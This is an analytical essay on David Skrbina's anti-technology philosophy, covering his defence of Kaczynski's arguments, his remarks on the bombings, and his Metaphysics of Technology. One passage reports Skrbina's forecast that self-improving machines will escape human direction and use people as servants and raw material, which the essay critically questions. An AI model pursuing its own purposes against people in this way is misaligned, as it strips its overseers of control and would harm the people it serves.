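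The conclusion does not follow from the premises, though Skrbina says that "the logic is sound" and invites readers to challenge the premises. A doctor who cannot cure a patient's illness should not operate if the operation would do more harm than the illness. Kaczynski needs a further premise, that ending the system would be less terrible than letting it continue. He supplies it in his foreword, where he admits that collapse would be a disaster but expects a later collapse to be worse. Skrbina includes the same premise in his 2015 summary, as a choice between great but survivable pain now and catastrophic pain later.

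Neither man shows that most people would survive the pain. Skrbina himself attributes the growth of the world's population to advanced agriculture and medicine. If he is right, a sudden end to both would leave billions of people without enough food or medical care.

### How far does he accept determinism?

The essay opens by claiming that technology "determines or shapes" everything people do. Skrbina later calls it beyond our rational control "for all practical purposes". The course notes describe him as close to accepting technological determinism, which seems right. But he also writes that people can choose between simple, manageable tools and complex, enslaving ones, a choice that strict determinism would rule out.

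He doubts human control of technology mainly because inventors cannot foresee what their inventions will do. Henry Ford did not anticipate urban sprawl or global warming, and the inventors of chlorofluorocarbons, once common in aerosol cans, did not know the gases would damage the ozone layer. Skrbina thinks such surprises are unavoidable with advanced technology and become more dangerous as it grows more powerful.

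The ozone example also counts against him. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out these gases, and industry replaced them. People had not foreseen the harm, but they corrected it. Kaczynski could answer that they had only swapped one chemical for another and left the system intact. That would fit his distinction between controlling one device and controlling technology as a whole. But then no number of successful reforms could count as evidence against him.

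Skrbina favors a simple, low-tech life. When critics ask whether he wants everybody to live in a cave, he replies that people have always used tools and that the only question is which ones. He thinks a good life "requires almost nothing at all", and points to the ancient Greeks, who built a great society without electricity or plumbing. But the Greeks relied on slaves for much of the work that machines now do, so they are a poor example of simple tools making people free.

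He answers the objection that nobody can now choose such a life by saying that anyone who believes this has conceded Kaczynski's point, since a person without a choice is a slave to the system. That conclusion is too hasty, because someone may be unable to abolish electricity and still be free to choose a career, a religion or a government.

In the essay, he says that drastic action is needed and wonders whether the system contains "the seeds of its own destruction", but he does not explain how society should make the change. He set out his own programme only later, in *The Metaphysics of Technology*.

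Skrbina held much of the essay's outlook before he and Kaczynski exchanged letters. He had argued in his thesis that personal autonomy narrows as society grows more powerful, and he had read critics of industrial society since his student days. He credits Kaczynski with treating technology as the root of modern problems, putting dignity and freedom first, and making revolution central to the argument. His view of reform changed most clearly. In 2003 he asked Kaczynski why reform would not work, and by 2015 he was calling the case for ending the system "straightforward and rational". Kaczynski probably helped to persuade him, though Skrbina had known the manifesto since 1995 and does not say which argument changed his mind.

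### What he said about the bombings

Skrbina rejects Kaczynski's violence most plainly in the introduction, where he writes, "His tactics were deplorable, and I for one do not endorse such actions." He also calls the life sentence a just punishment. Moen considers Skrbina very sympathetic to Kaczynski but stresses that he does not endorse the calls for violence.

Skrbina is softer on Kaczynski in other passages. He writes that hikers and the Forest Service kept intruding on Kaczynski's life in Montana, and calls this "a kind of war" in which Kaczynski "began to defend himself". Kaczynski later killed a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and the president of a forestry association, and Skrbina does not suggest that any of these men had intruded on Kaczynski.

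He also assures readers that the book does not advocate violence and mentions it only indirectly. Yet in the foreword to the same edition, Kaczynski tells revolutionaries to act "without renouncing a priori the most extreme forms of action". The phrase leaves open the possibility of killing, though it does not instruct anyone to kill. It is missing from the foreword as reprinted in 2022.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Mich. Prof*, Skrbina told the Chronicle in 2012 that Kaczynski had sent the bombs mainly as leverage to get his manifesto published. "In a sense he had this larger cause, which is a noble cause," he said. He added that if the threat to humanity or the planet proved real, Kaczynski would undoubtedly have been right about the technological system.

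The remark is praise for the cause, not the bombings, and its last part is conditional. If the condition were met, that would show only that Kaczynski was right about the danger. The explanation of his motive also fits the end of the campaign better than the beginning, since he sent the newspapers his manifesto 17 years after the first bomb.

Skrbina went furthest in his reply to Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin, who had written about Kaczynski in The American Reader in October 2013. The magazine asked for the reply but never printed it, and it appeared elsewhere in 2015. Skrbina begins with an American helicopter attack in Afghanistan that killed five people, all civilians according to local officials. He asks why the attack caused so little outrage when people still condemn Kaczynski for killing three.

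It is a fair question about public attitudes, but it doesn't excuse Kaczynski. Consistency would require condemning both his killings and the Afghan deaths. Skrbina instead distinguishes them by their results, calling the Afghan deaths pointless but saying that Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", forced the problem of technology into public view. He concludes that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won". Skrbina never says that the killings were justified, but he does count the publicity in their favour. His "may have been" is also weaker than the "were" he used in 2010, and the comparison leaves out the 23 people Kaczynski injured.

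Sagar (2026) reports in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* that Kaczynski's manifesto is still a bestseller. He also reports that a letter in which Kaczynski had predicted the end of human-centred mathematics spread online in November 2026, after an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis. Luigi Mangione, who killed a health insurance executive in 2024, also admired Kaczynski and had written in his journal that Kaczynski's mistake was to kill indiscriminately.

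In the same reply, Skrbina objects to attacks on Kaczynski's personality, but he readily questions his opponents' motives. In the introduction, he had described those who dismiss Kaczynski as simple-minded politicians, jealous intellectuals and apologists for big business. He now adds that technology destroys the kind of thinking people need to overcome it. Anyone who disagrees can then be treated as another victim of technology, which makes the claim very hard to test.

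### The debate with Peter Ludlow

Young also organised two public panels on Kaczynski, one at Rutgers University and one at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in 2013. Skrbina gave a partial defence. In *Technology's dark side is getting brighter*, Dow gives a second-hand account of the Austin event and names Skrbina's opponent as Peter Ludlow, a philosopher at Northwestern University. Dow reports that Skrbina distanced himself from Kaczynski's crimes but cited phone addiction, stress and mental disorders, and doubted that people could take the good in technology without the bad.

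Ludlow published his side in *What the Unabomber Got Wrong*, on Leiter Reports. He calls the manifesto "a smorgasbord of critical reasoning fails" and suggests that teachers could use it to train beginners in spotting fallacies, though he leaves the examples to his lecture slides. He also explains alienation differently. He argues that technology is as natural to people as dams are to beavers, and that people become alienated when companies stop them from opening, understanding and changing what they own, as when Apple makes an iPhone hard to reprogram. His remedy is hacking, by which he means learning how everyday devices work and putting them to new uses.

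Skrbina does not seem to have published a reply, but his introduction suggests one. He agrees that people are toolmakers by nature and objects only to advanced tools. A beaver can build and repair its own dam, but no single person can build a phone, even with the plans. Kaczynski drew a similar line. According to Moen, he accepted water wheels and blacksmiths' work, which a small community can manage without outside help, though Ludlow says Kaczynski rejected everything invented since hunter-gatherer times.

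In response, one of Ludlow's readers suggested that technology could alienate people through its complexity alone, even if all software were open to inspection. Another noted that most people cannot look inside a television or a dishwasher either, so if closed devices alienate their users, Kaczynski was "basically right". Ludlow could reply that people need only the freedom to open their devices, or to ask someone who can. That freedom would address Apple's restrictions, but people would still depend on a system they cannot run for themselves, which was Kaczynski's complaint.

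## What does The Metaphysics of Technology argue?

Skrbina set out his own programme in *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015), five years after publishing his introduction to Kaczynski's writings. He asks what technology is, what it does, and how people should respond to it. He answers that technology is "mindful creation", that it is part of a universe-wide process nobody controls, and that people should still dismantle much of technology.

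Metaphysics is the study of what reality is fundamentally like, and few philosophers think technology needs a metaphysics. Skrbina quotes the American philosopher Don Ihde, who wrote in 2010 that "there is no essence of technology". Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, described a new generation that prefers to study particular devices in their settings. Skrbina objects that most devices pose only a limited risk, so anyone who assesses them one at a time will never ask where they are heading together. That is a good reason to study technology as a whole, but it does not show that technology has an essence. Planners can study a city's traffic, which behaves in ways no single car does, without supposing that it has an inner nature.

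He also thinks that analytic philosophers, who break a problem into parts and test arguments much as scientists do, cannot judge technology fairly. In his view, their way of thinking is itself technological, so they have a "conflict of interest" and will always conclude that tools are neutral. He proposes a "synthetic metaphysics" instead, in which philosophers consider whole phenomena and judge them morally. But his own earlier work suggests that analysis does not commit anyone to a favourable view of technology. In it, he laid out Kaczynski's case in five numbered steps, which concluded that the system must end, and praised its logic.

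Skrbina told Marshall that there are virtually no philosophical critics of technology today, and dismissed Albert Borgmann and Andrew Feenberg as lukewarm. Borgmann worried that devices like central heating provide warmth without the shared work of keeping a hearth, and wanted to protect activities like cooking and making music. Feenberg wants ordinary people to have more say in how engineers design things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes a tradition, including Heidegger, Ellul and Marcuse, whose members are almost all openly critical of technology. Most of them wrote decades ago, so Skrbina may be right about the present. But mild criticism is a fault only if technology is as dangerous as he believes, and he has to show that separately.

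### What he takes from Heidegger and Ellul

In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology leads people to see everything as stock available for use, a river as a supply of water power and a forest as a supply of timber. He called this way of seeing "Enframing".

Skrbina agrees with Heidegger that technology is dangerous, beyond human control and closely tied to energy. He also agrees that human making continues the creation that goes on in nature. But he finds Heidegger's concept of Enframing too vague to be useful and denies that modern technology marks a fundamental break with what came before. He adds that animals also use tools, that no theory of technology can ignore the environment, and that technology involves mind. Heidegger hoped that art and a watchful attitude might save people, but Skrbina thinks people will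 have to do more. He also accuses Heidegger of taking nearly all his central ideas from two earlier German writers, Friedrich Dessauer and Friedrich Juenger, without acknowledging them.

Jacques Ellul, a French theologian and sociologist, argued that technology had become an autonomous force that determines every part of human life. The publisher's summary of *The Metaphysics of Technology* calls his case persuasive but says he neglected its metaphysical basis, which Skrbina tries to supply. Ellul may not have needed one. If companies adopt a faster machine because their rivals will otherwise undersell them, competition already explains why the machine spreads, and a metaphysical explanation has to account for something that competition does not.

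### From the expanding universe to human tools

Skrbina's explanation begins with physics. He told Marshall that as the universe expands, a difference in temperature grows between matter and radiation. He thinks this difference drives the growth of complexity, much as heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one drives an engine. Wherever energy is abundant, he argues, matter organises itself into "dissipative structures", which keep their form by using up a flow of energy. A whirlpool in a draining bath, for example, lasts only while the water runs. Through this process, the universe progressed from atoms to stars and heavy elements, and then to planets, complex molecules and life.

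He then interprets this history through two Greek words, *technê*, meaning making, and *logos*, meaning rational order. Aristotle used *technê* for human making, but Heraclitus and the Stoics believed that a *logos* ordered the cosmos, and the Stoics described it as a creative fire. Skrbina sides with Heraclitus and the Stoics, and counts any rearrangement of existing things into a new order as *technê*, including the formation of a star from gas. Since everything comes into being this way, he calls the universe a *pantechnikon*, a single process of technical creation. His thesis had tied technology to the flow of energy through a society, and he now extends that idea to everything.

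On this view, human technology is only the latest stage. People find plenty of energy on Earth and use it to build tools, which let them capture more energy and build more complex tools. Skrbina says that people are involved in this process but do not ultimately control it, and he told Marshall that "we literally cannot help ourselves."

Skrbina's physics is partly right. Because the universe has expanded, the night sky is very cold, so the sun can shed heat into it and living things on Earth can use some of the energy on its way. But it is gravity that pulls gas together into stars, and nuclear reactions that keep them hot. Order in one place also requires greater disorder somewhere else. A freezer turns water into neat crystals, but it releases more heat into the kitchen than it removes from the water. Skrbina holds that order prevails in the long run, whereas physicists usually expect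 the stars to burn out and the differences in temperature to fade, so it is hard to see why he concludes that the universe "strives for order".

Abundant energy also does not always produce much complexity. The moon receives about as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, but after more than four billion years it has no rivers, weather or life. Venus receives nearly twice as much and has fierce winds but no known life. A flow of energy makes complex structures possible, but what forms depends on many other conditions.

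The next difficulty is the word *technê*. If it covers every kind of ordering, then a snowflake is a product of technology, and "nobody can stop technology" means only that nobody can stop things from forming patterns, which few people would dispute. But Skrbina's readers are worried about cars, computers and weapons. To reach a conclusion about those, he has to use "technology" in its ordinary sense, and what he established about snowflakes and stars does not necessarily apply to them.

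*Logos* has a similar problem. Skrbina accuses Heidegger, Ellul and Borgmann of lapsing into mysticism, but a universal intelligence that guides all creation sounds at least as mystical. He told Marshall that he would restate the Greek idea in terms of energy, structure, order and complexity. Physicists can accept *logos* if it is only a name for these, but then nothing in it is intelligent or has a goal, and the physics does not support treating it as anything more.

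Even if complexity had to increase, this would not make any particular technology inevitable. The Aztecs and the Incas ran large empires without wheeled transport, although craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals. Airlines flew the supersonic Concorde from 1976 to 2003 and then went back to slower planes. Skrbina could answer that these are details and that technology as a whole kept growing more powerful, which is a reasonable defence of a general trend. But he also predicts that technology will end up ruling people. That is one of many possible outcomes, and the trend alone does not show that it will happen.

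Skrbina argues that the drive toward order is, like gravity, a natural law that does not depend on what people do. But gravity only limits what builders can do and does not determine whether they build a hospital or a prison. To know whether they can refuse a machine, people need to know about its costs, its owners and their own laws, which they cannot infer from the expansion of the universe.

### Do societies shape their technology?

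Most scholars of technology now put more weight on these social causes. Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, recalls that determinism swept the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Some determinists praised technology for modernising society and others blamed it for a crisis of culture. Scholars later largely abandoned determinism for the view that different cultures can receive modern technology in different ways.

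Social constructivists hold that people decide what a technology becomes. The bicycle is a common example. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeler, which was fast and dangerous. Other riders wanted something safer, and by the 1890s manufacturers had settled on a low frame with two equal wheels. On this view, the modern bicycle was not technically inevitable, and different customers might have led manufacturers to another design.

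A more moderate group thinks that technology and people influence each other. Phones change how people talk to each other, but people also find uses for phones that the makers never planned, and they can learn to limit the harm. This view is harder for Skrbina to dismiss because its supporters already accept much of what he says about technology's power over people.

Skrbina replies that both groups miss the larger metaphysical picture by concentrating on the human role. But human choices could still shape technology even if his metaphysics is right, just as a baker decides whether to make bread or cake although chemistry governs everything that happens in the oven. Skrbina also regards human beings as products of *technê*. This makes human decisions part of the technological process, so he cannot also treat them as powerless against it.

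The fact that constructivists are now the majority does not refute Skrbina. A designer can choose the shape of a bicycle without controlling whether the world industrialises. But Skrbina must show that human choices make no lasting difference at the larger scale, and his physics does not show this. He also gives little weight to technology's benefits, as in his introduction to Kaczynski's writings. If technology brings both benefits and harms, how people use it matters a great deal.

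One can also reject the idea that humans are in charge without becoming a determinist. *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism* (2022) proposes that concrete technologies, rather than humanity, are the main agents in producing the world people live in. It emphasizes particular inventions and what each changes, so its account does not require a single force behind them all.

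### From human tools to self-developing machines

Skrbina divides the history of technology into two phases. In the anthropogenic phase, people made tools for their own purposes. It began when they learned to control fire and make simple implements, and it lasted until about 1200. Skrbina thinks these tools allowed societies and cultures to flourish. In the autogenic phase, technology develops itself for its own purposes. This phase is not yet complete, but he expects it to be soon. He forecasts that intelligent, self-aware computers, along with tiny machines and products of biotechnology, will improve themselves without human help and use people as servants and raw material.

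The date is hard to defend, because spectacles, the printing press and vaccines all came after 1200, and people made them for human purposes. Skrbina could say that each device serves its user while the whole system increasingly does not, but he would need a way to tell when the balance shifted. His later criticism of educational technology also raises doubts about the earlier phase. In *The soul of philosophy in a soulless age*, he recalls the ancient argument that writing misleads learners because written words are dead, unlike a conversation with a teacher, and he considers this criticism even more relevant in an age of computers and laptops. If writing already had this effect in Plato's Athens, technology was failing its users some 1,600 years before the supposed turning point.

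The two phases are also hard to reconcile with his criticism of Heidegger. Skrbina denies that modern technology is a fundamental break, yet he describes a change from tools that serve people to machines that rule them. He can answer that one process continues throughout and only its effects change, much as water obeys the same laws before and after it boils. But then he needs to explain what caused the effects to change around 1200, and the general growth of complexity is too gradual to be the cause.

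His forecast combines several claims that need separate evidence. A machine could help design its successor without being aware of anything, and an aware machine could still do what people ask. A machine that pursued harmful goals would be dangerous whether or not it was aware.

By late 2026, AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is consistent with Skrbina's forecast, but people still directed much of the work. This help is not evidence that the systems were self-aware or had their own purposes.

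Skrbina does not seem to have said anything publicly about AI since 2023. In his interview with Marshall, from 2017 or later, he named super-intelligent AI, autonomous robots, killer drones and nanotechnology as looming problems. He also asked whether technology was already autonomous or soon would be, and whether people should try to prevent this. He left those questions open, which is more cautious than the forecast in his book.

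### Creative reconstruction

Skrbina's remedy is what he calls creative reconstruction, in which people deliberately dismantle advanced technology and live with much simpler tools. He told Marshall that this would probably mean a society without electricity or fossil fuels, and with far fewer people. He considers creative reconstruction the best hope for long-term human survival. According to the podcast notes for *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina*, he gave a graduate course on technology and sustainability at the University of Helsinki in 2020. The notes also include an invitation to join his "Anti-Tech Collective".

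Skrbina is a determinist who believes that people cannot stop complexity from growing in the long run, but he still urges them to delay it. To the objection that there is no point in asking people to stop advancing technology if they cannot help it, he answers that they can oppose the process "at least for awhile", and so gain decades, centuries or perhaps millennia. This position is consistent, just as a doctor can give useful advice about how to live longer even though everyone dies eventually.

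This answer weakens determinism, however. Recorded history covers only about five thousand years, so people who could hold technology back for millennia would control it on any timescale that matters to them. Determinism would then be a claim about the very distant future and would no longer support the view that people today are helpless.

Skrbina also has to explain why people could use this power to dismantle technology but not to guide it. Giving up electricity everywhere would require almost every government to agree and to enforce the agreement for generations. Governments that could do that could presumably do something easier, such as banning the most dangerous machines and keeping the water pumps. Skrbina might reply, as Kaczynski did, that breaking a system takes less foresight than steering it. That may be true of sabotage, but Skrbina is proposing an orderly retreat, which would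 need careful planning to keep everyone fed. Any country that refused to join would gain a large military advantage.

The fall in population is the hardest part. In 1800, when there was no electric power and most of the world burned little coal, about a billion people were alive. Today there are more than eight billion. If every couple had only one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and births would fall to an eighth of their present level in about three generations. Older people would keep the total higher for decades after that. A society that shrank this slowly would need modern farming and medicine for most of a century, but Skrbina expects machines to become autonomous soon. Dismantling the system faster would risk the same shortages of food and medicine as the sudden collapse that Kaczynski wanted.
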